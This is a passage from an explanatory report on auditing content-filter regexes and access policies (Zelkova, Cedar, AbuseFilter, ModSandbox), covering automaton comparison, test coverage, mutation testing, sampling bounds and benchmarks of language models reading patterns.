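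The checker found 56 previously unknown bugs in five open-source programs with 482,000 lines of code, and raised 25 false alarms. It needed 175 short annotations in the code to supply missing information. In 50 of the bugs, the program used outside text, such as a command-line argument, as a pattern without checking or escaping it. The other six, all in the search engine YaCy, escaped the text in a way that breaks if the text contains `\E`, the marker for the end of the escaped part.

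None of the bugs was a malformed pattern written directly into the code. Spishak and colleagues suspect that ordinary testing had already exposed bugs of that kind.

In one of the 50 bugs, a program put `\b` before and after each search word to match it as a whole word. A forum filter could easily do the same with a moderator's word list. If the moderator then added "$100" to stop a scam, the resulting pattern, `\b$100\b`, would be valid but could never match, because `$` means the end of the text.

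The developer of the real program fixed the bug by escaping the word first. In the forum filter, this would produce the equivalent of `\b\$100\b`, which catches "US$100" but still misses "win $100". A `\b` matches only where exactly one side is a word character, and in "win $100" the first `\b` would fall between a space and a dollar sign. The type system would accept both this pattern and the Maven pattern `\d+\.d+` because they are valid.

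### Comparing two patterns exactly

A program can determine whether two versions of a pattern match the same texts. It does this by turning each pattern into a finite automaton, an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a text one character at a time, and its current state and the character determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the text matches if the automaton ends in one of them.

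Suppose somebody tidies up `^(cat|dog)$` by removing the parentheses, which leaves `^cat|dog$`. Both patterns run as searches, and `$` matches only at the very end. The comparison then has five steps:

1. Work out which whole texts each search accepts. The old rule accepts only "cat" and "dog". The new one accepts any text that begins with "cat" or ends with "dog".
2. Build an automaton for each. The old rule needs eight states: the start, one each for "c", "ca", "cat", "d", "do" and "dog", and one for texts that can no longer match. The new rule also needs eight. Four track progress towards an initial "cat", including the start, and four track how much of "dog" the text currently ends with.
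3. Take the complement of the old automaton by swapping its accepting and non-accepting states. It now accepts everything except "cat" and "dog".
4. Run the new automaton and the complement side by side on the same text. The combination accepts a text only if both do, which happens when the new rule catches it and the old one doesn't.
5. Search the combination for an accepted text, trying shorter texts before longer ones.

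The table follows the search along one path.

| Text so far | Old rule | Complement of old rule | New rule | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | No | Yes | No | No |
| ca | No | Yes | No | No |
| cat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| cata | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The witness string is "cata". The string "adog" is just as short, and the order in which the program tries letters determines which one it finds first. In a chat filter, the old rule blocked only the messages "cat" and "dog". The new one also blocks "category five hurricane" and "I walked the dog".

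To check the opposite direction, the program combines the complement of the new rule with the old rule. It finds that no text of any length is accepted, which proves that the new rule still catches everything the old one caught. The program can rule out every text by checking pairs of states, one from each rule's automaton. Each automaton has eight states, so there are 64 pairs, and only 12 of them can occur here.

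An auditor can use the same procedure to answer most of their questions about a list of rules. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are again the matched sets of two rules.

| Question | What the program computes | The answer is yes if the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Do two rules match the same inputs? | *M*₁ minus *M*₂, and *M*₂ minus *M*₁ | Empty both times |
| Does rule 1 cover all of rule 2? | *M*₂ minus *M*₁ | Empty |
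| Can two rules match the same input? | The overlap of *M*₁ and *M*₂ | Not empty |
| Is rule *k* dead in a first-match list? | *M*ₖ minus (*M*₁ ∪ … ∪ *M*ₖ₋₁) | Empty |

The last row covers cases that comparing rules in pairs would miss, such as the forum filter whose first two rules together covered every member.

An auditor can also compare a rule with a simple statement of the most it should accept. For host names, GitHub recommends the pattern `(^|\.)example\.com$`, which accepts example.com and its subdomains but not "notexample.com". Comparing this with GitHub's repaired host-name pattern, `^((www|beta)\.)?example\.com`, would produce a witness such as "example.coma", which exposes the missing `$`. The shortest witnesses often look this harmless, so the auditor has to notice that the same error can let through an attacker's host name.

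### Where exact comparison stops working

Some short patterns need enormous automata. The search `a.{9}$` looks for an "a" in the tenth place from the end. Because the text could end after any character, the automaton has to track which of the last ten characters were a's, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Each additional place doubles the number, so `a.{19}$` needs 2²⁰ states, or just over a million.

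Finite automata can't handle backreferences. The pattern `^(.+) \1$` uses one to catch a message that repeats itself, such as "free nitro free nitro". The repeated part can be any length, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't store text of unlimited length. Few patterns have this problem in practice, since researchers have converted about 96% of regexes from real software into automata.

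The automata must also reproduce the engine's behavior, including its case flag and how it interprets `$`. Otherwise the program may prove that two rules are equivalent when the engine treats them differently. Because an automaton only accepts or rejects a text, two masking rules can pass the comparison and still hide different parts of a message.

### Comparing whole policies

Access policies contain more than patterns, since a rule may depend on who is asking, what they want to do and where the request comes from. Programmers compare such policies using a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

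Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool for the policies that control access to data and services on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. These policies refuse every request by default. An allow statement can permit a request, and a deny statement overrides any allow statement, whatever their order. Zelkova therefore translates a policy with allow statements *A*₁, *A*₂, … and deny statements *D*₁, *D*₂, … into this formula:

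(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or …) and not (*D*₁ or *D*₂ or …)

The solver checks whether policy *X* permits anything that policy *Y* refuses by looking for a request that makes "*X* and not *Y*" true.

Backes and colleagues use a university course as an example. Policy *X* lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read all the course's files, except that students can't read the answers. The solver finds that *Y* permits everything *X* does, but also lets anyone on the internet who isn't a student in the course read every file, including the exam answers.

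A second example shows why searching the text for suspicious words isn't enough. Two policies let anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from one named source. They are identical except that one prefixes the condition with `ForAllValues`. With this prefix, the condition also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can write to the queue. A checker that flags every policy open to "anyone" would flag both, while Zelkova flags only the one that is really public.

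When Backes and colleagues published their paper in 2018, AWS was using Zelkova a few million to tens of millions of times a day. The S3 storage service used it to mark each customer's storage as public or not public, and Amazon's security team used it to scan internal accounts and open a ticket for each violation. Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds, even though the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

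General-purpose solvers sometimes failed on questions that look easy. Two of them couldn't determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, though none does, because every string that fits the first pattern also fits the second. Amazon added a third solver, which uses the automaton method, and ran all three at once. If none finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", which an auditor shouldn't mistake for a pass. At the time, Zelkova also didn't show the user the request that proved a difference, though Backes and colleagues planned to add this.

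Other companies have built similar tools. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that checks whether accounts belonging to Stedi, a software company, could ever read customers' data. But *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by engineers who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That may be right for a policy with a few plain statements, but the queue policies are also short, and a reader could easily overlook the effect of the prefix.

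### Agent permissions

AWS also develops Cedar, an open-source policy language that leaves out features such as loops to make policies easier to analyze. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies and finds rules that can never take effect. AWS has proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the tool's translation of policies into formulas is correct.

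The announcement includes a photo-sharing app with one long rule that lets users view their own photos, and other people's PNG and JPEG files if those aren't private. A programmer splits this into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, everybody may view PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, though the two look equivalent. The third rule overrides the first, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Making privacy an exception to the second rule, instead of a separate rule, restores the original behavior.

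In March 2026, AWS began offering Cedar policies to all customers of AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the policies and refuses anything they don't permit. Customers can write the policies themselves or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

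AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the analysis looks for mistakes in the result. Its examples involve an agent that handles refunds and discounts:

- A rule permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have two tiers, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
- A rule permits a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.
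- One rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second always wins, so the first is dead.

If the analysis finds such an error when someone attaches policies to the gateway, the operation fails and returns a description of what would otherwise have been a silent bug.

The analysis can also compare an update with the previous version. In AWS's example, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited-edition product. An update adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This shrinks the exception, although the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it couldn't before, and the tool reports the new version as more permissive.

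AWS writes that this feedback makes the language model's translations significantly more accurate, but doesn't give a figure.

### The program needs something to compare with

According to AWS's documentation, the agent checks can identify policies that are overly permissive or overly restrictive. Without a second policy to compare against, however, a solver can detect only the extremes, such as a rule that permits everything or nothing. Suppose a manager asks for automatic refunds up to $100 and the language model writes $1,000. The solver won't flag the error, because the rule still permits some refunds, refuses others, and doesn't conflict with any other rule.

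The same goes for the Maven pattern. A program that compares it with the corrected version immediately finds that only the original matches "0.d" and only the corrected version matches "0.0", but anyone who has the corrected version already knows about the bug.

A program can check whether a policy is "public" only after someone defines the word. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of Zelkova's conditions for calling a policy public is that it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. A person had to choose that number, and if it is too high, Zelkova can correctly prove that a policy isn't "public" while thousands of strangers have access.

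An auditor can often write down part of the intent even when the whole is too complicated. For example, Stedi doesn't need a complete description of who may read what in order to check that its staff can't read customers' data. But this check can only catch rules that allow too much, so a rule that blocks everyone would pass.

### Do people switch noisy checkers off?

Programmers may not use a checker that raises too many false alarms. In *Fixing Vulnerabilities Automatically with Linters*, Rafnsson, Giustolisi and colleagues surveyed more than 250 add-ons for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. They found few security rules, and many of those raised a lot of false alarms, which they argue leads programmers to disable them.

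They didn't measure how often this happens, and they rely on earlier user studies for the claim that false alarms put programmers off. They also report that the most popular security add-on had 135,000 downloads a week, although its own page warned of many false alarms. That seems to be evidence against the claim, but download counts don't show which rules programmers left on. Spishak and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Three of their five development teams kept running the regex checker after fixing the bugs, even though about three in ten of its remaining warnings had been false.

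Some ESLint rules also had silent bugs of their own. One rule was supposed to find database queries that an attacker could manipulate, but it ignored any query whose database connection wasn't named `connection`, `connect` or `conn`. A checker can therefore report no problems because it skipped the code it was supposed to check.

Projects can turn off a single check and keep the rest. GitHub's *Code scanning* (2022) explains how to exclude a CodeQL query that isn't relevant to a project, but this also hides any real mistakes the query would have found later. For patterns in which each anchor is supposed to apply to only one alternative, SonarSource recommends the narrower solution of adding parentheses, as in `(^\s+)|(\s+$)`. These don't change what the pattern matches, but they make the intention clear.

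Exact comparison doesn't raise false alarms in the same sense, because every difference it finds is real if the model of the engine is correct. But the difference may be deliberate. Someone who adds fifty gambling sites to a blocklist already knows that the new list is stricter, and would soon start ignoring a report of "more restrictive" after every such edit. The comparison is more useful when the author expects no difference, as with the photo-sharing app, or a difference in only one direction. For the blocklist, the program would then report only sites that the old list blocked and the new one allows.

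## What can test strings and past traffic reveal?

A program can compare two patterns, but an auditor often has only one. The auditor or the rule's author can still usually look at a single message and decide whether the rule should catch it. Tests and samples of real traffic both depend on such decisions.

### How much do developers test their patterns?

In 2018, Wang and Stolee measured how much pattern-matching code was reached by tests in 1,225 Java projects on GitHub that had automated tests. The projects called Java's whole-text matching functions in 18,426 places, and the tests reached only 3,093 of these calls (16.8%). At the other 15,333, a pattern could have matched everything or nothing without causing a test to fail.

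The researchers also recorded which strings the tests gave to each pattern. They collected 15,096 patterns with an average of 60 strings each, but a small share of the patterns accounted for most of the strings. The median pattern had two strings, and 42% had only one.

| Strings used in the tests | Patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only matching | 6,029 | 39.9% |
| Only non-matching | 4,941 | 32.7% |
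| Both | 4,126 | 27.3% |

The tests for 72.7% of the patterns therefore used only matching strings or only non-matching strings. Tests with only non-matching strings can't detect a pattern that never matches anything. For example, the Maven pattern `\d+\.d+` passes any test that checks whether it rejects "abc". Tests with only matching strings can't detect a pattern that matches everything, like the filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia.

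Patterns may have been tested even less in 2018 than the study found. It counted a pattern as tested if it ran during a test, even if the test didn't check the result, and it left out projects without any tests. The study also covered only Java and whole-text matching, whereas most blocklists match a pattern anywhere in the text.

No later study seems to have repeated the measurement. *Is Reuse All You Need?* recorded strings from tests in the same way for Java, JavaScript and Python, but used them to compare ways to write new patterns. The percentages above also predate the use of language models to write tests, so they may not describe today's projects.

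### Which parts of a pattern do the tests reach?

Programmers often check which lines of code their tests run, but this is a weak check on a pattern, because a pattern usually takes up one line and a single string is enough to run it. Wang and Stolee instead turned each pattern into an automaton and measured how much of the automaton the test strings visited.

Their automaton for `\d+` has five states with seven arrows between them. It starts in state 0, moves to state 1 after one digit and to state 2 after a second, and stays there for any further digits. From state 1 or 2, any non-digit leads to state 3, including a marker that the engine adds at the end of the text. The text matches if the marker led to state 3, but after any other character the next step leads to the error state, e. If the text doesn't begin with a digit, the automaton goes straight from 0 to e.

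The table shows how coverage grows as a tester adds strings. An arrow pair is two arrows in a row, such as 0 → 1 → 2.

| String added | Path | States visited | Arrows | Arrow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 0 → 1 → 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| "1001" | 0 → 1 → 2 → 2 → 2 → 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| "u" | 0 → e | 5 of 5 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| "100u" | 0 → 1 → 2 → 2 → 3 → e | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

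Adding "1u" and "11u" covers the last two pairs. Without a non-matching string, the tests cannot reach state e. For the 15,096 real patterns, their tests visited on average 59% of the states, 29% of the arrows and 24% of the arrow pairs.

Wang and Stolee then tried Rex, a program that uses a solver to generate strings that match a given pattern. They compared its strings with the developers' matching strings for 7,926 patterns. With the same number of strings, Rex's covered 33.6% of the arrows and the developers' covered 33.8%. Generating ten times as many strings raised Rex's coverage only to 36.9%, partly because it generates no non-matching strings and so never reaches the error state. Wang and Stolee suggest altering Rex's strings or giving it the complement of the pattern.

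Generated strings aren't labeled with whether the pattern should match them. For the Maven pattern, Rex might produce "4.dd", which matches. A programmer who wonders why a version number contains letters will find the bug, but saving the string as a test that "4.dd" must match would make the bug a requirement.

Even test strings that cover every state of a rule can't show that its author forgot a case. For example, "scam", "scams" and "spam" together reach every state of a whole-text check for `scams?`, but testing them doesn't reveal that the check misses "scammer".

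### Strings close to the boundary

Developers know they miss cases. *Regexes are Hard* quotes one who found it "Tough to imagine all edge cases to test". Another tested with whatever data the live system had received, but admitted that this input "can't be 'universal'".

A more systematic method is to look for near misses. The tester takes a string that the rule should catch and changes one detail so that it no longer should, then does the reverse. Here are some results for the blocklist pattern `free nitro`, run as a search that ignores case:

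| Message | Should the rule catch it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get FREE NITRO here | Yes | Yes |
| free nitr0 | Yes | No |
| free, then two spaces, then nitro | Yes | No |
| Free nitrogen for your tires | No | Yes |
| Nitro isn't free | No | No |

The pattern `\bfree\s+nitr[o0]\b` gets all five right. It still misses "free-nitro", which shows why the tester should keep adding strings after the first repair.

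EGRET, a program by Larson and Kirk, can automate some of this work. It follows the paths through a pattern's automaton and tries characters at the edges of each range. As *Is Reuse All You Need?* explains, for `[b-d]` it might choose a, b, d and e, where a and e are just outside the range. Çakar and colleagues used EGRET to generate matching and non-matching strings for their tests of regex engines.

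It helps to choose test strings before writing the pattern, because someone who has just written one tends to think of the cases it already handles. Morazán, Minić and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Recipe and Recipe-Based Errors for Regular Expressions*, teach students to work in this order. In one exercise, students describe DNA sequences in which "cag" occurs at least twice in a row. They write an ordinary function that checks for this, then the tests, then the regex. One test checks that a part of the pattern rejects a single "cag", which is a near miss. They also generate random strings from the finished regex and check them with the function. If the regex and the function disagree, at least one is wrong, though a student who misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both.

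### Testing the tests with small faults

Mutation testing measures whether a set of test strings would reveal a mistake in a pattern. A program makes a small change to the pattern and runs the tests on the changed version, called a "mutant". If every result stays the same, the tests don't distinguish the mutant from the original.

*MutRex*, by Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene, describes a tool that does this for regexes. Suppose an author wants to match three digits, a full stop and three more digits, but writes `[0-9]{3}.[0-9]{3}`, leaving out the backslash before the dot. The author has tested three strings with a whole-text match, and all three gave the right result.

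One of MutRex's changes turns a special character into an ordinary one, which gives the mutant `[0-9]{3}\.[0-9]{3}`:

| String | Should match | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123.456 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 123456 | No | No | No |
| 12.345 | No | No | No |
| 123A456 | No | Yes | No |

The first three strings are the author's tests, and they don't distinguish the two patterns. The second has no full stop, but the original rejects it only because it is one character too short. To find a string that does distinguish them, MutRex compares the two automata and picks a text that only one accepts, such as "123A456". It shows this string to the author, who says it should not match, so the original is wrong and the mutant is right.

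In ordinary mutation testing, the programmer assumes that the original is correct and the mutant is faulty. MutRex doesn't need this assumption, but it does rely on the author having come close to the correct pattern, so it won't suggest a whole alternative that the author never thought of.

*Fault-based test generation for regular expressions by mutation* lists 14 kinds of change, which the researchers collected from books and websites about common mistakes. The changes include swapping upper and lower case, widening a range by one character and replacing `*` with `+`. The paper also defines a mutation score, the percentage of these changes that a set of strings detects.

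A person has to judge every string, so the tool tries to use few. It skips a mutant that an earlier string already exposes, and it can look for one string that exposes several mutants. In an example from Arcaini and colleagues, the string "AB" exposes two mutants of the pattern `aB([a-z]*)`.

MutRex doesn't support anchors or `\b`, which many mistakes in safety rules involve, but an auditor can delete or alter them by hand. Suppose the tests for `^(www|beta)\.example\.com$` are "www.example.com", which must pass, and "evil-example.net", which must not. Deleting the `$` changes neither result, so these tests wouldn't reveal a missing `$`. The auditor should add "www.example.com.evil-example.net", which must not pass but would if the `$` were missing.

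### Replaying past posts

Test strings contain only what the tester thought of. Before a new rule affects anyone, a moderator can also run it on the forum's old posts, which contain spellings, topics and jokes that nobody would have invented.

*ModSandbox* tested a tool for this. The researchers surveyed 50 Reddit moderators and interviewed five who had configured AutoModerator themselves. The interviews revealed four difficulties:

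- Moderators couldn't estimate a rule's effect in advance.
- They had trouble finding wrongly removed posts even after the rule was running, because they depended on complaints or on reading long logs.
- They often didn't know how to change a rule to prevent an error from recurring.
- They couldn't always tell which part of a rule had caught a post.

The tool imports posts from a forum, colors those that a draft rule would catch, and shows their share of the total in a bar. It also highlights the keyword that caught each post and counts the posts each keyword catches. In the researchers' example, a rule with the keywords "IT" and "engineer" catches more than 70% of the posts on a forum about computing careers. One likely reason is that "IT" also catches the word "it".

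To save moderators from reading everything, the tool ranks posts by how likely they are to be errors. A language model called Universal Sentence Encoder turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The moderator picks some examples of posts the rule should catch, and the tool averages their vectors to get a vector **c**. It then computes the cosine similarity between **c** and the vector **v** of every other post:

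similarity = (**v** · **c**) / (|**v**| |**c**|)

The tool lists the posts that the rule caught from least to most similar, because those with low similarity are probably over-matches. It lists the posts that the rule didn't catch in the opposite order, because those with high similarity are probably under-matches.

Twenty moderators took part in the user study. Ten wrote rules with a basic system that could search and sort posts, then improved them with ModSandbox. The other ten used the basic system both times, and their results showed how much people improve just from a second try. Everyone worked with the same 595 posts from one week in May 2021. Task A was to catch posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and task B was to catch posts related to COVID-19.

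In the ModSandbox group, the first drafts of the rules for task A caught between 6 and 552 of the 595 posts. The moderator whose rule caught 552 used the tool to cut that to 108, and the group's final rules caught between 19 and 275. Six of the ten moderators in the control group didn't change their rules on the second try.

The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the rules within each group agreed on which posts to catch. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

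| Group and task | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system twice, task A | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| ModSandbox second, task A | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Basic system twice, task B | 0.773 | 0.676 |
| ModSandbox second, task B | 0.614 | 0.732 |

Agreement rose in the ModSandbox group and fell in the control group. But it remained low for task A, and for task B the ModSandbox group ended slightly below the control group's starting level. The researchers also point out that people can agree on the same mistake.

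The study doesn't report whether the final rules were more accurate. Two annotators had labeled the posts, but they disagreed too often (Cohen's kappa of 0.45 for task A and 0.67 for task B) for the researchers to use the labels as an answer key. For instance, the annotators couldn't agree on whether a post about lockdowns was about COVID-19, so it was unclear which posts the rules should match.

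The other measures are weaker evidence. For task A, the posts that the rules caught became more similar to the examples, but the improvement across the group was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers also measured similarity with the same method the tool uses to rank posts, so moderators who followed its suggestions would tend to score better whether or not the suggestions were right. The rules became more elaborate too, and the average number of keywords for task A rose from 10.6 to 16.8. The researchers regard this as a benefit, but in Wool's firewall study, more complex rule sets had more errors.

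The ranking worked well for task A, putting many of the relevant posts near the top. For task B it was little better than sorting by date or votes, probably because posts that mention COVID-19 can be about almost anything. One moderator worried about relying on it: "I'd be afraid that focusing on these will miss important posts." The concern is reasonable, because posts rank higher when they resemble known examples, and a new kind of spam may not resemble them.

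### Batch tests and log-only mode on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's filter software has a similar but simpler tool, a test page where a volunteer can run a draft filter on recent changes and see which ones it would have matched. The volunteer can narrow the test by user, date, page title or type of action.

A request on Wikimedia Phabricator points out that this test covers the last 100 changes, while many filters apply to only one namespace, a section of the wiki such as articles or talk pages. If another namespace is much busier, few or none of the 100 changes are relevant, and the volunteer learns almost nothing about false alarms. The request was for a way to test the last 100 changes within one namespace.

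Replaying an old edit can also give a different result, because a filter may check the account's age or edit count, and both have changed since the original edit. A volunteer points this out in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create a front end for making unit tests for filters*, a request from 2018 that was still open in March 2026. The requester was always afraid of breaking a filter while editing it, and wanted to save a group of edits that the filter must match and another that it must not. The software would then refuse to save a new version of the filter that failed either group. At present, checking 100 saved cases would mean using the test tool at least 100 times.

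*New test tool*, another open request in dy_yol, proposes testing a new version of a filter on everything the old version caught. This would show whether a narrower filter still catches the edits it should, but not which edits both versions miss.

AbuseFilter could not replay some actions. Developers have since added support for uploads, deletions and page moves, but not for user blocks, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Actions other than `edit` cannot be retrospectively tested in AbuseFilter*.

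The test tool can be faulty too. Dalba (2015), in *Testing filters against individual changes always fails to match the filter*, reports that one test page on the Persian Wikipedia showed "did not match" for every filter, even for the condition `2>1`, which is always true. Anyone who had tested only harmless edits would have thought the filter was working. A tester should therefore begin with a condition that must match.

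After the batch test, volunteers can run a filter in log-only mode. They save it without an action such as a warning or a refusal, so it logs matches but lets the edits through. They read the matches and turn on the action once few or none are wrong. Unlike a batch test, this uses the live system and current account data. Over-matches harm nobody during the trial, but harmful edits also get through.

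Like Reddit's moderation logs, the filter log doesn't show what the filter missed. The number of matches may also change once the filter starts blocking edits, because people may reword their blocked edits and try again.

### Planted violations

A rule with an empty log may be broken or dead, or it may have had nothing to catch. The earlier formula for quiet logs gives *q*, the probability that a working rule would have had no matches so far. To work out how likely the rule is to be broken, the auditor also needs *b*, the share of such rules that are broken. If a broken rule never matches, then:

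P(broken | no matches) = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

Suppose that 10% of rules are broken, a number invented for illustration. A working rule that should match about once a month has a 16% chance (*q*) of no matches in eight weeks. If the rule has no matches in that time, the probability that it is broken rises from 10% to 41%. For a rule against something that happens once in ten years, *q* is still 90% after a year, so a year without a match raises the probability only to 11%.

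A planted violation is a quicker test. Someone deliberately sends the live system a harmless input that the rule must catch. Two of the five moderators interviewed for *ModSandbox* already did this by posting from throwaway accounts. The test is meant only to prove that the rule is running at all, so it is useful even though, as *ModSandbox* points out, a few imaginary posts don't represent real ones. It checks the pattern together with the engine, the settings, the order of the rules and the action.

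A test input should do no damage if the rule fails. To test a coding agent's deny rule for `git push *`, for example, the auditor can ask the agent to run `git push --dry-run`, which uploads nothing. The auditor should then check that the rule blocked the command, because the language model might have declined to run it regardless of the rule.

A rule that blocks everything would also catch every planted violation. The auditor should therefore also send a near miss, such as the message about nitrogen, and check that it gets through. The auditor should repeat both tests whenever the software changes, even if nobody has edited the rule. On Wikimedia Commons, filter 31 would have passed such a test in September 2016 and failed it in November. Wu similarly found the 67 empty checks by breaking something on purpose.

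A volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator relays a simpler suggestion to run each filter on one dummy edit, one dummy account creation and one dummy page move. The test looks only for errors and ignores whether the filter matches. It would have exposed the trailing commas if the software had repeated it after the parser changed.

### What does a clean sample prove?

To find out how much real abuse gets past a rule, someone has to read a random sample of the traffic the rule allowed, because planted violations don't show this.

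Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen allowed posts and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all allowed posts are violations, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean posts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of allowed posts are violations.

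Even 1% of a large number of allowed posts can be more than the rule catches. For example, a forum's rule might have allowed 100,000 posts last month and correctly blocked 200. The last column shows the largest share of all violations that the rule could have missed.

| Posts read, all clean | Upper bound for *p* | Violations allowed, at most | Share of violations missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
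| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 33% |
| 13,500 | 0.022% | 22 | 10% |

With 300 clean posts, the auditor can't rule out that the rule misses five out of six violations. They would need about 13,500 clean posts to show that the rule misses at most one in ten.

If the sample contains violations, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* for one and 6.3/*n* for two. The auditor can't discard that sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no violations. After repairing the rule, the auditor needs a fresh sample to test the new version. The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes every violation. If the reader notices only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*.

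Sampling works better when the auditor knows where violations are likely. Suppose the 100,000 allowed posts include 40 violations, and 36 of these are among the 5,000 posts in which a new account shared a link. A simple random sample of 1,000 posts has a 33% chance of containing at least one violation. If the auditor instead reads 800 of those 5,000 posts and 200 of the others, the chance is over 99%. This is a stratified sample, and the request to test Wikipedia's filters by namespace follows the same principle.

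Even if all 200 posts sampled from the other 95,000 are clean, the upper bound is 1.5% of that group, or 1,425 violations. Stratifying makes it much easier to find examples of what a rule misses, but a firm limit on the total still requires a large sample from the biggest group.

The auditor also has to weight the results. If 6 of the 800 risky posts are violations and none of the other 200 are, the estimate is 6/800 × 5,000, or about 38 missed violations. Treating all 1,000 posts as one random sample would give 6/1,000 × 100,000 = 600, which is 16 times too high.

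## Can a language model find the errors?

An audit requires deciding whether a rule should catch each test string or sampled post, and a language model can do this quickly. It can also read the rule and point out what looks wrong. To find a bug this way, the model has to work out what the pattern matches and compare that with what the rule's author wanted, and a repair also requires writing a better pattern. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

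### Working out what a pattern matches

A model can misread even a very short pattern. In an example from *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a model had to decide whether `100*` and `1(0*)` are equivalent. It said both describe a 1 followed by zero or more 0s, and it listed "1" among the strings that `100*` matches. But the star applies only to the second 0, so `100*` requires at least one 0. With whole-text matching, "1" is a witness string that only `1(0*)` accepts, and a program that compares automata would find it immediately. A reviewer who made the same mistake would think `nitro!!*` catches "free nitro", although the pattern requires an exclamation mark.

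Models do better when they only have to say whether a string fits a simple pattern. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested this with `ab(abc)+` in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, and all the proprietary models newer than the GPT-3 series had perfect scores. Because the test used a single easy pattern, the result mainly shows that the models can interpret the notation.

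*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) presents a much harder test, ChomskyBench. Of its 115 tasks, 24 concern regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The tasks typically require several results, such as how many steps an imaginary machine takes on a given input and which state it ends in. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

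| Model | Regular-language tasks with every part right | Average share of parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 58.4% |
| o3 | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 56.9% |

Only two tasks separate first and second place. The scores probably understate how well these models would judge a safety rule, because a moderator needs to know only whether a message matches, not how many steps the match takes. Still, a best score of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' conclusion that models have "reasonable competence" at tasks such as validating regexes.

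When the models failed, they usually understood the task but made mistakes carrying it out. Dong and colleagues had another model grade the wrong answers. All seven models graded this way scored higher for understanding the terminology than for applying the machine's rules. Asking the same question many times didn't help. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 5.8% of the regular-language tasks, and taking the most common of 32 answers lowered this to 4.5%. Its reasoning mode, which works through a problem at length before answering, raised the score to 20.8%. Repeated agreement from one model therefore shouldn't count as confirmation in an audit, since the model may misread the pattern the same way each time.

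To determine everything a pattern matches, a model would have to do something equivalent to building the pattern's automaton. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, January 2026) tested three models on this task with 90 problems from textbooks and websites and 180 new ones. All three had first answered 50 factual questions about automata correctly.

| Problems solved | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
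|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New problems | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New problems, with instructions to reason step by step | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New problems, trying four construction methods | 24.1% | Often timed out | 54.0% |

All three models could build an automaton for strings of a's and b's in which the third-to-last letter is an "a". They all failed when the "a" had to be fourth-to-last and "bb" could not come before any "a". Gemini's automaton accepted "aaa", which has only three letters.

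Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on remembered solutions. But 74 of the 180 new problems were rated hard, so the drop may come partly from difficulty. Many of the new problems were also deeply nested expressions that no moderator would write, and the pattern in a typical blocklist looks more like the familiar problems. An auditor should worry, though, that the models struggled to combine conditions they could handle separately, because old safety rules often consist of a simple condition and many exceptions.

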